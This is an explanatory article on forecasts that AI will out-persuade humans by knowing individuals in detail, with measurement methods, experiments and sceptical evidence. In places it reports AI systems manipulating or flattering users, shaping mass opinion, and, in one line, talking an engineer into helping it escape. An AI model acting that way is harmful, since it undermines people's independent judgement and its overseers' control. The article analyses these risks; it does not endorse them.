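# Forecasts that AI will become superhumanly persuasive by knowing individuals in detail

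## What the forecast says and how persuasion is measured

Superhuman persuasion is the ability to change what people believe, prefer or do more effectively than the best human persuaders can. Some people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to gain this ability. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made this forecast in a social media post on 25 October 2023 that drew 3.7 million views. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* quotes him as expecting AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and as saying this might lead to "some very strange outcomes".

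In that sentence, Altman predicted that AI would become more persuasive than people and that it would do so before it surpassed them in general ability. The second prediction is more surprising, because few would doubt that an AI better than us at everything would also be more persuasive.

Altman named no date, no task and no group of humans for AI to beat. Lee (2023) noted in a Fox News report, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, that Altman did not elaborate on the strange outcomes. Lee also collected reactions from commentators. One saw nothing superhuman in the chatbots of the day, while another thought some AI was already superhuman. Both could have been right, because the term was undefined. Altman returned to the subject in October 2025. Accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than a deliberate takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam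 Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

The idea that AI will gain its advantage from detailed knowledge of each individual is older than the chatbots and does not come from the 2023 post, which doesn't mention personal data. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) warned in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that whoever knows a person's habits, finances, health and friends has considerable influence over that person. A commenter on the LessWrong page *my brush with superhuman persuasion* applied this idea to AI, writing that it can discover "every person's deepest secrets, fears, and desires" and work out what will make each person give in.

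This claim could be false even if Altman's forecast comes true. AI might out-persuade everyone in a way that works equally well on strangers, such as by knowing more facts. Personal data might also help AI a little without making it as persuasive as a good salesman. People use personal knowledge to persuade too, and a spouse or an old friend knows more about a person than most databases contain. For personal data to explain a superhuman advantage, AI has to get more of it than human persuaders can, or use it better.

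### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Writers disagree about whether manipulation is a kind of persuasion.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, counts both rational persuasion and manipulation as forms of persuasion. Rational persuasion offers facts and sound reasons, while manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) classifies them the same way. Susser and his co-authors instead use "persuasion" only for openly offering reasons that a person can weigh, and define manipulation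 as hidden influence, so they don't count it as persuasion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats persuasion and manipulation as overlapping but not equivalent.

Nobody has found a test that cleanly identifies manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that philosophers have often defined it as influence that is neither coercion nor simply rational persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) challenges the idea that manipulation must be hidden with the examples of nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which people commonly call manipulative even though the target can hardly fail to notice them. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) finds that defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason misses some cases and wrongly includes others, such as testimony. People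 often believe what others tell them without consciously reasoning about it, and that is unlikely to be manipulation. Some evidence also suggests that patients are more likely to agree to an operation when the surgeon reports a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate. Although the survival figure is true, ethicists still disagree about whether choosing it for that reason is manipulative.

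Real attempts at influence also mix fair argument with manipulation. El-Sayed and her co-authors give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied manipulation in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, but named their main outcome "persuasive efficacy" because a measured change in a participant's belief may come from fair argument, manipulative cues or both. They counted the cues separately and found that how often a model used them did not consistently predict how much it influenced people.

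### Four levels of skill

Calling AI persuasion "superhuman" requires a scale. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, offers an admittedly crude one with four levels. The table loosely matches these levels with the people recruited to compete against AI in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026).

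| Level | Linch's illustration | Nearest group in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Median person | None | 132 crowd workers from an online survey platform |
| Median professional | Salespeople making sales, diplomats negotiating | 19 canvassers from a fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations |
| Best humans | Bill Clinton in face-to-face political talk, Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai in diplomacy | 56 debaters, each at least a semifinalist in a major international competition |
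| Beyond any human | Meaningfully better than all of these in several important dimensions | None possible |

The row for the best humans is the least reliable. Competitive debaters train to impress judges, which is related to changing a stranger's mind in a chat window but is a different skill. To partly address this, the researchers ran a four-round tournament on the chat task itself with 1,154 crowd workers and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against AI. This selected for the right skill, but only among ordinary crowd workers. The researchers acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than anyone they tested.

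All of these contests took place in typed text between strangers, where Clinton's skill in person would count for little. Showing that AI is better than international debaters at shifting strangers' views on British policy by text chat is far short of showing that it is better than any person at persuading anyone of anything. Linch's definition of persuasion is wider still, and includes capturing attention, building relationships and devising new ideologies. By that definition, a system could win every typed argument and still not reach the top rung.

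### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one basic design. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used it on 76,977 British adults. Each participant received a political issue at random, rated their agreement with a position on it from 0 to 100, and wrote a few words about why. Chance then decided who would talk to a language model under instructions to argue for the position, and who would go into a control group with no persuasive conversation. The conversations could run from two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards everyone gave their rating again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings:

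*effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group*

In an invented example, 2,000 people rate the statement "the city should charge drivers to enter the centre" and are randomly split into a treatment group and a control group of 1,000 each. Both groups start with an average of 40. After talking with the AI, the treatment group averages 52. The control group, which talked with nobody, averages 42 when asked again, perhaps because the questions made people think or because some answered carelessly the first time. The effect is 52 − 42 = 10 points. Looking only at the treatment group would give 12 points, including two that would have appeared without the AI. The subtraction is valid because the groups differ only by chance, so the control group's 42 is a fair estimate of what the treatment group would have averaged without the conversation.

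The measured effect is an estimate, and its precision depends on the number of participants. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7.8 to 12.2 points with 1,000 people in each group. With 100 people in each group, it runs from about 3 to 17, too wide to distinguish a modest persuader from an excellent one. Researchers narrow the interval by adjusting for each person's first rating, which removes much of the variation that existed before the persuasion attempt.

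A 10-point effect does not mean that 10% of people changed sides. An average shift says nothing about who moved, or whether they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Here are three invented groups of 100 people, with control groups that stay put:

| Starting ratings | Who moves | Average shift | People who cross 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people at 20, 50 at 60 | Everyone, by 10 points | 10 | 0 |
| 50 people at 20, 50 at 60 | 20 of the opponents, by 50 points | 10 | 20 |
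| 100 people at 45 | Everyone, by 10 points | 10 | 100 |

In the top row, opponents become milder and supporters become firmer, which would change no votes in a referendum. In the bottom row, the same average shift reverses the result. The two measures also differ in real data. In the 2026 experiments, AI moved attitudes by an average of about 14 points, while 48% of the people who had opposed the position and then talked with AI ended up supporting it. The 48% also has no control group subtracted, so it includes anyone who would have switched sides anyway.

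Effects from different experiments are often not comparable, even when all of them are measured in points. One reason is that the control groups differ. In the 2025 experiments, control participants had no persuasive conversation; in 2026, they chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic; and in the study by Akbulut and her co-authors, they read information cards that already favoured one side. A five-point effect relative to people who read slanted cards is not equivalent to a five-point effect relative to people who saw no persuasive material. The effect also depends on which participants the researchers count. In the 2025 experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points among all participants and 15.2 among those who had initially disagreed, whose views could shift further.

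Participants can also change a rating without giving anything up, so some experiments measure behaviour. In the last of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and recorded the percentage they donated to the charity Save the Children. Each percentage point is an average of one penny per person. A 10-point effect could mean that everyone gave ten pence more, or that one extra person in ten gave the whole pound.

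### Three kinds of tailoring

Tailoring means choosing or writing a message to fit what the persuader knows about its recipient. The term covers three quite different practices, and much of the argument over personal data depends on which of them a given experiment tested.

**Tailoring by recorded traits** uses facts such as age, sex, education, party or personality. Campaigners call it microtargeting. The firm Cambridge Analytica, its most notorious practitioner, claimed in 2016 to fit political advertisements to voters' personality traits by combining data on their social media use with results from online quizzes.

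**Tailoring by stated reasons** uses what the person has said about the issue. In the first of their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial rating and written explanation before the conversation began. If someone opposes a road charge because their mother lives across town, a model given that reason can respond to it. Being told that the same person is 52 and votes Conservative would help the model much less.

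**Live adaptation** needs no stored information about the person. The persuader reads each reply and adjusts the next message to it, which El-Sayed and her co-authors list among the reasons why conversational AI carries a new kind of risk. The 2025 experiments came closest to measuring the effect of this by comparing a conversation with a fixed 200-word message by the same model. Conversation was more persuasive by 2.9 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o and by 3.6 points for its GPT-4.5. (In relative terms, these are increases of 41% and 52%, both from about 7 points to about 10.) But a nine-minute conversation also contains more material than a 200-word message and holds attention longer, so adaptation can account for only part of the gain.

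These distinctions affect how to read a finding that "personalization added little". When researchers compare a chatbot that has a participant's data with one that has none, both adapt to what the participant types. The comparison therefore measures only what the data add to that adaptation, and the difference could be small even if the adaptation itself makes a chatbot much more persuasive. Experiments also don't always separate the other two kinds. The later 2025 experiments supplied the participant's ratings and reasons together with nine further items, including age, party and trust in AI, so their results cannot show which of these had an effect.

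The forecasters also imagine AI knowing much more about each person than nine items. Susser and colleagues described commercial profiles in 2019 that often held thousands of data points per person, and the LessWrong contributor meant secrets that people would not type into a survey.

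## The case that knowing the individual will make AI superhumanly persuasive

Dario Amodei made the claim most directly in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and his essay describes what could go wrong once AI is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. One of the dangers he discusses is propaganda. He shares the common worry that the Chinese government could use TikTok to influence children, but he expects "a personalized AI agent that gets to know you over years" to be "dramatically more powerful", because it could use its knowledge of a person to shape all of their opinions.

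He reasons from the effects that chatbots already have. Some users have developed delusions during long conversations with a chatbot (often called "AI psychosis"), and others have a chatbot as a girlfriend. He thinks far more capable models that are part of people's daily lives, and learn about them over months or years, could probably brainwash "many (most?) people" into any ideology. That prediction goes well beyond the evidence, which doesn't show that a model can lead an ordinary person to an opinion somebody else picked. People who fall in love with a chatbot were often looking for company, and those who develop delusions may have been vulnerable beforehand.

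Amodei thinks AI this powerful could be as little as one or two years away, though he says its effects on society might take a few years longer. He also writes that nothing in the essay is meant to convey certainty "or even likelihood".

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told *60 Minutes* in October 2023 that AI would be very good at convincing people because it would have learned from every novel and all of Machiavelli (Hogg, 2023). That argument does not depend on knowing the person being persuaded. By October 2025 he was emphasising personal data, telling the comedian Jon Stewart that "once you have enough information about somebody, you know what will trigger them" (The Singju Post, 2025). He said that anyone who wanted to corrupt the American midterm elections would need detailed data on citizens. As a rudimentary precedent he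 gave the Brexit referendum, in which he said Cambridge Analytica had used voters' Facebook data to target advertisements, though he added that nobody had properly investigated whether this decided the result.

Hinton expects AI to surpass people emotionally as well as intellectually, and so to become better at emotional manipulation. TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation* quotes him as saying that studies had already found AI as good as a human at manipulating someone, and better if the two "can both see the person's Facebook page". The article doesn't identify the studies. If the finding is right, the AI's advantage must come from making better use of the page rather than from having more data, because both persuaders see the same page.

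Hinton and Altman disagree on timing. Hinton told Stewart that AI will be "much better than any person at persuasion" when it is much smarter than us, and said most experts expect it to be that smart within 20 years. In his 2023 post, Altman predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion before it became superhuman at general intelligence.

Altman's worry had changed by October 2025, when he spoke to the economist Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler. He recalled being warned never to think himself immune to propaganda, because the propagandists "just haven't found the right thing for you yet". The warning implies that everyone has a weak spot, which personal data could help a persuader find, but the scenario Altman went on to describe hardly needs such data. He imagined the whole world talking to one model, which keeps learning from those conversations and "just subtly convinces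 you of something" without anyone intending it. A model that nudged everyone in the same direction would be more like a very large newspaper than a persuader who knows you. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he found people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

Earlier in the same conversation, Altman had said he wants to build an assistant that connects to all of a person's services and "gets to know you over your life". He presented this as a benefit, but such an assistant would closely resemble the agent that Amodei fears.

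### Two arguments from before ChatGPT

The interviews and Amodei's essay give conclusions with little reasoning behind them. Two older essays supply more of it.

In *Persuasion Tools*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that persuasion has a lot of room to improve. Many strategies work only in a version that suits a particular kind of target. No human persuader gets enough attempts to find that version, but an AI with access to millions of conversations might. He imagined a system that had learned how people in one demographic react to a debate about machine consciousness. In 90% of cases, a certain line of questioning flusters them. If the system then sympathises and changes the subject, half of them go along with an argument for machine rights a week later, compared with a normal rate of 10%. He made these numbers up to show what such a system might know. The system has to know its target well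 enough to place them in a group, but most of its knowledge comes from conversations with other people.

Kokotajlo was much less alarmed than this example suggests. He labelled the essay speculation, expected progress to be gradual and slow, and thought defences would improve too. He gave a 5% chance that persuasion tools would prove a more important problem than AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But he thought modest gains could matter, for example if an AI coach made a person's requests 30% more likely to succeed.

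Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, argues that persuasion today is limited by a shortage of personal attention, which AI could supply in enormous quantities. Short messages from strangers barely change anyone's politics, which Barnes finds unsurprising because evolution should have favoured people who were hard to manipulate. Friends and partners probably influence us far more, although she admits that good data are hard to get. As a lower bound on what is possible, she suggests imagining the most charismatic humans with plenty of time and a lot of data on one target.

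Barnes described three systems and gave each a probability. A system meets her standard if it has about an even chance of working on a given person.

| System | What it has to achieve | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The person relies on it over friends for questions they can't check, and lets it filter their news | 30% |
| Companion | After some months, the person has an emotional bond with it, and it influences their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
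| Highly competent persuader | The person trusts it above other sources for the next few days, despite a warning that it may be lying | 15% |

Each figure is the chance that the system becomes technically possible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI can do long-term strategic planning. Barnes saw reasons to expect such systems within five to ten years, between 2026 and 2031. She called the numbers "very made-up".

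Her essay contains the best available argument for Altman's claim that persuasion will come first. A conversation takes minutes or hours, so a model can try something and soon learn whether it worked. It can also begin by imitating skilled human persuaders. A model learning to plan across many domains for months gets far fewer attempts and much slower results.

The assistant and the companion only have to be as persuasive as a trusted adviser or a spouse, not superhuman in any single relationship. One company or government could control the opinions that millions of them express at once, which would be new.

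### The argument step by step

None of the forecasters lays out the whole argument. Put together from their statements, it has five premises:

1. Knowledge: AI models can learn a great deal about each person.
2. Tailoring: they can turn that knowledge into messages that persuade the person better.
3. Compounding: more capable models gain more persuasive power from the same knowledge.
4. Feedback: developers can train the skill on the results of millions of conversations.
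5. Accumulation: repeated contact moves a person further than a single conversation does.

If all five hold, AI should become steadily better at persuading individuals as models improve and people spend more time with them, and at some point it should overtake the best human persuaders. The premises don't say when, or how far past them it would get. The forecasters also lean on different parts of the argument:

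| Forecaster | Knowledge | Tailoring | Compounding | Feedback | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Used | Central | – | Central | – |
| Barnes | Used | Used | – | Central | Central |
| Hinton | Central | Central | Implied | Used | – |
| Altman (2025) | – | – | – | Central | Used |
| Amodei | Central | Central | Implied | – | Central |

Altman's accidental takeover scenario relies on feedback and doesn't require AI to know individuals. If tailoring messages to individuals turned out to be worthless, Amodei's comparison with TikTok would be much weaker, but Altman's scenario would be unaffected.

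The premise that AI will know individuals in detail looks like the easiest to grant. People tell assistants about their work, health and relationships, and Altman wants to connect the assistant to everything else. Amodei thinks a powerful enough AI could read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. The premise would be doubtful if models' judgements about individuals turned out to be little better than guesses from age and sex. It would also support the argument less if what models learned had no bearing on the opinions at stake, for example if an assistant had someone's shoe size, sleep pattern and bank balance but no information about why they oppose a new road.

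As a basis for tailoring arguments, Barnes points to which of a person's beliefs rest on which others. Suppose two people refuse a vaccine, one because a cousin fell ill after a dose and the other out of distrust for drug companies. A manufacturer's safety data might reassure the first, but the second would probably dismiss it. A persuader who knew each person's reason could choose an argument that addressed it. If experiments found that a model with data on its targets persuaded no better than the same model without any, that would be evidence against tailoring, though its strength would depend on whether the data included the targets' reasons.

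Barnes worked out what feedback might cost. At $20 an hour, $100 million pays for 5 million hours of people's time, or 30 million ten-minute conversations, after each of which the person reports their opinion. That is nearly 400 times the number of participants in the British experiments of 2025. Hinton adds that AI systems can pool what they learn. MIT Sloan quotes him as saying that whenever one copy of a model learns something "all the others know it", and reports his comparison with a doctor who has seen 100 million patients. (Chatbots pool lessons from their conversations only if the developer trains on them.)

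Barnes also saw the weakness in this premise. People's opinions are easy to collect straight after a conversation, but their answers may be insincere or may not last. A model trained on those answers could become excellent at getting people to say they agree without lastingly changing their minds. Evidence that such training raises immediate ratings but doesn't change later behaviour would count against the premise. Commercial feedback has a different problem, since customers reward what pleases them. In the future Barnes considered most likely, assistants get their best ratings by making compelling arguments for what the user already believes and weak ones for the other side. Such an assistant would know its user very well but would mostly reinforce their existing views.

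Accumulation depends on how much of each shift survives until the next conversation. In an invented example, every conversation moves a person by 2 points, and a fraction *r* of the total so far remains when the next one begins. After many conversations the total levels off at

*2 ÷ (1 − r)*

The ceiling is 4 points if half the effect survives and 20 if nine-tenths does, so a weak persuader who talks to someone every day can overtake a much stronger one who visits once a year. Barnes makes the related point that an AI doesn't have to convince people permanently if they trust it enough to come back before the effect wears off. The premise is therefore consistent with some fading. To refute it, a study would have to show that little of the effect remains by the next conversation, or that later conversations move people much less than early ones. The formula assumes that the tenth conversation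 is as effective as the first, which may not be true.

### What compounding means

Compounding is a positive interaction between a model's capability and its data on the person. To measure it, take a weaker and a stronger model and find the persuasive effect of each, with and without the data:

*compounding = (strong model with data − strong model without) − (weak model with data − weak model without)*

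Each bracket is the number of percentage points the data add for one model. If the result is above zero, the data help the stronger model more, and the claim is true for those two models and that data.

Diminishing returns can look like a refutation. Researchers might find that each new generation of models improves on the last by less, or that each further fact about a person helps less than the one before. Both findings are compatible with compounding, as these invented effects show:

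| Model | No data | Some data | A lot of data | Total gain from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Middling | 8 | 12 | 14 | 6 |
| Strong | 10 | 16 | 19 | 9 |

Data have diminishing returns for every model. The strong model, for example, gains 6 points from the first batch of data and only 3 from the second. Capability also has diminishing returns. Without data, moving from the weak model to the middling one adds 4 points, and moving from the middling one to the strong one adds 2. The other two columns show the same slowdown. Yet the total gain from data grows with capability, from 3 points for the weak model to 6 for the middling one and 9 for the strong one. If data had added only 3 points to every model, the strong model would have reached 13 instead of 19.

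The definition measures compounding in percentage points. In proportional terms, data help the weak and middling models equally, raising the effect of each by 75%. But when the measure is points, any constant percentage boost counts as compounding, even a tiny one. If data increased every model's effect by a tenth, a 10-point persuader would gain 1 point and a 20-point persuader would gain 2, which meets the definition but is nothing like what Amodei has in mind.

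Neither Amodei nor Hinton argues for compounding directly. Amodei assumes it when he moves from today's chatbots to "much more powerful versions" that know their users better. Hinton's remark about the Facebook page fits the pattern, because the AI and the human are equally persuasive without the page and the AI is more persuasive with it. But he was comparing an AI with a person, and supporting the premise requires comparing weaker models with stronger ones.

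A study that gives personal data to a single model can't test compounding, however many people take part. The test needs at least four large groups. With 1,000 people in each and the same spread of ratings as in the earlier example (a standard deviation of 25 points), the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.1 points either side of the estimate, so the study could miss the 3-point difference between the weak and middling models in the table. Finding no significant interaction in a small study would therefore be poor evidence against the premise. A large study would provide good evidence against it if data added the same number of points to both models, or fewer to the stronger one.

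Personal data might add little to a very capable model's persuasiveness, for two reasons. The model may infer the same information from a few of the person's replies. Or, even without the data, it may already persuade nearly everyone who can be persuaded on a given question.

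## The case that minds are hard to move and personal data adds little

Two groups doubt this argument, for reasons that partly conflict. One thinks people resist persuasion from any source, so even a brilliant AI would move them only a little. The other, mostly researchers who run the experiments, accepts that AI persuades well but attributes this to facts and training that work on nearly everyone, and so thinks personal data adds little.

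### Why people might be hard to fool

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research centre CNRS, argues that listeners must benefit from communication on average, or they would evolve to stop listening. In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he gave the example of chimpanzees, which have little reason to trust each other and usually ignore someone who points to show them where something is. Humans accept far more information from others than any other great ape does, and Mercier thinks this openness could evolve only because they also became good at checking what they heard. He calls the combination "open vigilance".

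Mercier (2017) argues in *How Gullible Are We?* that people compare a message with what they already believe and consider whether its source is competent and well-meaning. Someone who hears from a stranger that the local bridge will close for a year might wonder whether the stranger would know, and whether he has a motive to mislead, such as owning the ferry that people would use instead.

Mercier thinks people mostly ignore claims they disagree with when they can't tell where the claims came from or argue with whoever made them. He therefore thinks people rejecting true information is a bigger problem than people accepting false information. People who refuse vaccines, for example, have usually heard the accurate account and rejected it. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, cite a meta-analysis that supports him. It covered more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries and found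 that people were good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that on this view AI persuasion would level off not far above that of the most charismatic humans, and Mercier agreed. Mercier also said he didn't know much about language models, and he was speaking before the large experiments of 2025 and 2026.

Those experiments are less damaging to Mercier's theory than they look, because he never claimed that arguments fail. When researchers give people a trick question in logic and then a sound argument for the right answer, most of those who got it wrong change their minds, even if they had felt sure. A chatbot that offers good evidence and answers objections should therefore persuade people. The evidence against the theory would be stronger if chatbots were just as good at persuading people of falsehoods.

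Early evidence on this favoured Mercier. Simon and Altay describe a study in which a chatbot greatly reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but not in true ones, such as the CIA's covert MK Ultra programme. More recent work is less reassuring. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on three experiments with 2,724 Americans, which tested whether models can promote false beliefs as easily as they refute them. At least in experiments, vigilance evidently doesn't always keep people from believing a well-argued falsehood.

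Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, hypothesizes that training chatbots to be useful may give them characteristics that get past people's checks without any inaccuracy or intent to deceive. A chatbot seems competent on almost every subject and has no personal stake in what it says.

### The shortage of attention

AI makes propaganda cheaper to write, but propaganda can only persuade people who read it, and reaching readers was already the larger expense. Mercier pointed out that a propagandist can already hire someone to write an opinion piece for a few thousand dollars. Getting more than a few hundred people to read it on Facebook costs far more, and he guessed that only one in 100 of those who click would finish it.

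Simon and Altay apply the same reasoning to elections. Campaigns, parties and interest groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 American elections, so voters already had more messages than they could take in. Most people also get their political news from a few sources they trust, and an AI can't easily become one of them by writing better.

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI at Oxford, still held this view after the 2026 experiments in which AI beat professional canvassers. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting people's attention the difficult one. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. That saving is modest given that AI makes the conversation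 itself almost free.

The attention argument is strong against floods of AI-written articles but much weaker against an assistant that people open several times a day, because it already has their attention. Sceptics can reply that someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet isn't attending to politics. In a 2024 survey that Simon and Altay cite, only 7% of people used generative AI for political news and information, and 27% trusted it for that purpose. Both figures date from when chatbots were much weaker than today's. Simon and Altay also expect people to distrust models that contradict them, as many conspiracy theorists already distrust Wikipedia. An assistant that pushed its opinions too openly might lose its users.

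### Acting against one's own interests

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. They don't expect AI to become superhuman in every field, and they predict that it won't be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

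The last few words of that prediction make it hard to test. Ratings can't test it, because people lose nothing by changing a rating, and a donation from a £1 bonus is a weak test, since many people give to charity willingly. Outside the laboratory, persuasion often changes behaviour less than incentives do. Simon and Altay note that campaigns urging people to eat well or stop smoking have achieved little compared with making healthy food cheaper or cigarettes more expensive.

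But a persuader doesn't always need people to act against their interests. A single vote almost never affects the voter's own life, so a voter risks about as little by changing it as by changing a survey answer. Amodei's worry about AI that shapes people's opinions could therefore come true even if Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is correct. Their prediction is more reassuring about fraud, or about an AI trying to talk an engineer into helping it escape.

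### What campaigns achieve on the doorstep

The best-known evidence that persuasion can have only small effects comes from American elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined the results of 40 earlier field experiments with nine new studies. The new studies, conducted with the door-to-door canvassing organisation Working America, recruited voters to online surveys that covered many subjects, so that few would connect them with the canvassing. Seven of the nine randomly assigned voters to hear either the case for a candidate or a placebo message. The other two compared how opinions changed over time among people the canvassers did and didn't reach.

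Campaign contact in the last two months before a general election had an average effect of about zero on how people voted. Kalla and Broockman's best guess from earlier experiments was that it persuaded one voter in 800, and the most optimistic estimate they could justify was one in 175. After adding their own studies, they estimated that phone calls and doorstep visits moved votes by 0.58 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

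The same organisation's canvassers were able to persuade voters in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, where they raised support for its candidate by about 11 points. They asked each voter which issue was most urgent for their family, then argued about the candidates' records on that issue. This is a simple form of tailoring by stated reasons, but it didn't make canvassing close to a general election effective enough for the studies to detect an effect.

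Campaigns did persuade people earlier in the year, but the effect had gone by election day. When they tried the same methods again shortly before the vote, they no longer worked even briefly:

| Campaign | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured near the election | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail in state legislative elections | 3.0 points | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Rick Perry's television adverts in a race for governor | 5.4 points | −0.2 | 1.2 |
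| Doorstep visits in Ohio's 2016 Senate race | 5.9 points | −0.2 | −0.8 |

Only the effects in the first column of figures are statistically distinguishable from zero. The television effect faded within a week.

Kalla and Broockman explain the pattern mainly by party labels. By the end of a campaign, voters have heard most of what they want to know, and for most of them it points towards the party they already support. Campaign contact does change votes in primaries and ballot measures, where voters aren't choosing between party labels.

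### What adverts achieve on a screen

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments that tested 49 adverts from the 2016 presidential campaign during the campaign itself. Over 29 weeks, 34,000 Americans watched campaign adverts or, in the control groups, a car insurance advert. On average, a campaign advert moved people's opinion of a candidate by 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

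A small average effect could hide large effects that cancel out. If an advert won over half of its audience and repelled the other half, an advertiser who knew which half each person belonged to could do very well by showing it only to the first. Coppock and his co-authors looked for such differences between Democrats, Republicans and independents, between attacks and positive adverts, and between closely contested states and other states. They found little difference. Democrats responded somewhat better to adverts for their own side, but Republicans did not. After allowing for chance, the effects on voting intentions had a standard deviation of about 2 points across the experiments.

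Their weekly results also suggest how researchers might come to overestimate the value of matching messages to audiences. One weekly estimate was almost half a point below zero on the five-point scale, and the largest positive estimate was 0.43, according to *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, which corrects several figures in the paper without changing its conclusions. Most of this spread was noise. If journals had published only the few striking results, theorists could have invented reasons why those adverts suited those voters.

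Survey panels are an artificial setting for watching adverts, but a test with real online adverts had a similar result. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found that adverts viewed more than 1.1 million times in total made only a small change to the Democratic share of the vote in the targeted areas.

### Whether these limits apply to AI

In experiments, AI that talks to people has been much more persuasive than adverts. The average effect of 9.4 points in the British experiments of 2025 is nearly eight times the 1.2 points above. Much of the gap could come from the subject matter, though, because the British participants discussed policy issues outside an election, while the Americans were judging two of the most famous people in the country during a presidential campaign. Simon describes a study in *Nature* that gives a fairer comparison. In it, AI conversations during election campaigns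 in the United States, Canada and Poland changed candidate preferences more than traditional video adverts do.

The American field studies also mostly tested one additional contact. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that many effects too small to detect might add up over a whole campaign, and Coppock and his co-authors make a similar point about adverts. Simon and Altay answer with a study in which 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 adverts each over eight months, with minimal impact. This is good evidence that repetition alone doesn't make a weak message persuasive. It is weaker evidence about an assistant that remembers a person's objection from last week and answers it, which the adverts couldn't do.

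Human canvassers have also exceeded the supposed ceiling on persuasion. In **deep canvassing**, the canvasser asks about a voter's views without judging them, and the two exchange personal experiences, such as a time when someone treated them badly for being different. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia*, a 2016 study in *Science*, Broockman and Kalla found that a conversation of this kind lasting about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people in South Florida for at least three months. In later experiments on attitudes to immigrants, they found that conversations with arguments alone had no effect, while otherwise identical ones that included an exchange of stories had a small effect that lasted at least four months.

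Kalla and Broockman, who produced these results, also found that ordinary canvassing has almost no effect before a general election, so the doorstep visit itself can't be what limits persuasion. They cite the Florida study as a recent exception to the rule that public opinion changes slowly. Deep canvassers also work without a file on the voter, learning what they need by asking, as a chatbot could.

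Sceptics can point out that reducing someone's prejudice isn't the same as getting them to vote against their party. The method may also depend on the listener believing that the stories are true, and an AI has no childhood or family to talk about unless it invents them. Mercier can accept the deep canvassing results more easily than a stricter sceptic could. He told 80,000 Hours that people do change their minds as evidence and arguments accumulate, especially from those close to them, as when individuals came to support gay marriage over several decades. He doubted that language models could add much to this process beyond better arguments. Amodei's agent would seriously test that judgement, because it would talk to its user every day for years and might come to feel like someone close to them.

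### If AI persuades, is it because it knows the person?

Kobi Hackenburg and Ben Tappin, who worked together on the British experiments of 2025, belong to the other group of sceptics. Their doubts don't depend on people being hard to persuade, since they have measured large effects from AI. According to Simon's summary of that research, post-training (further training that shapes how a model behaves) made models more persuasive when developers aimed it at persuasion, and so did instructing them to pack their answers with facts. Fitting the answers to a participant's attitudes and demographics "did not do very much". The election study in *Nature* also found that relevant facts and evidence accounted for most of the persuasive effect.

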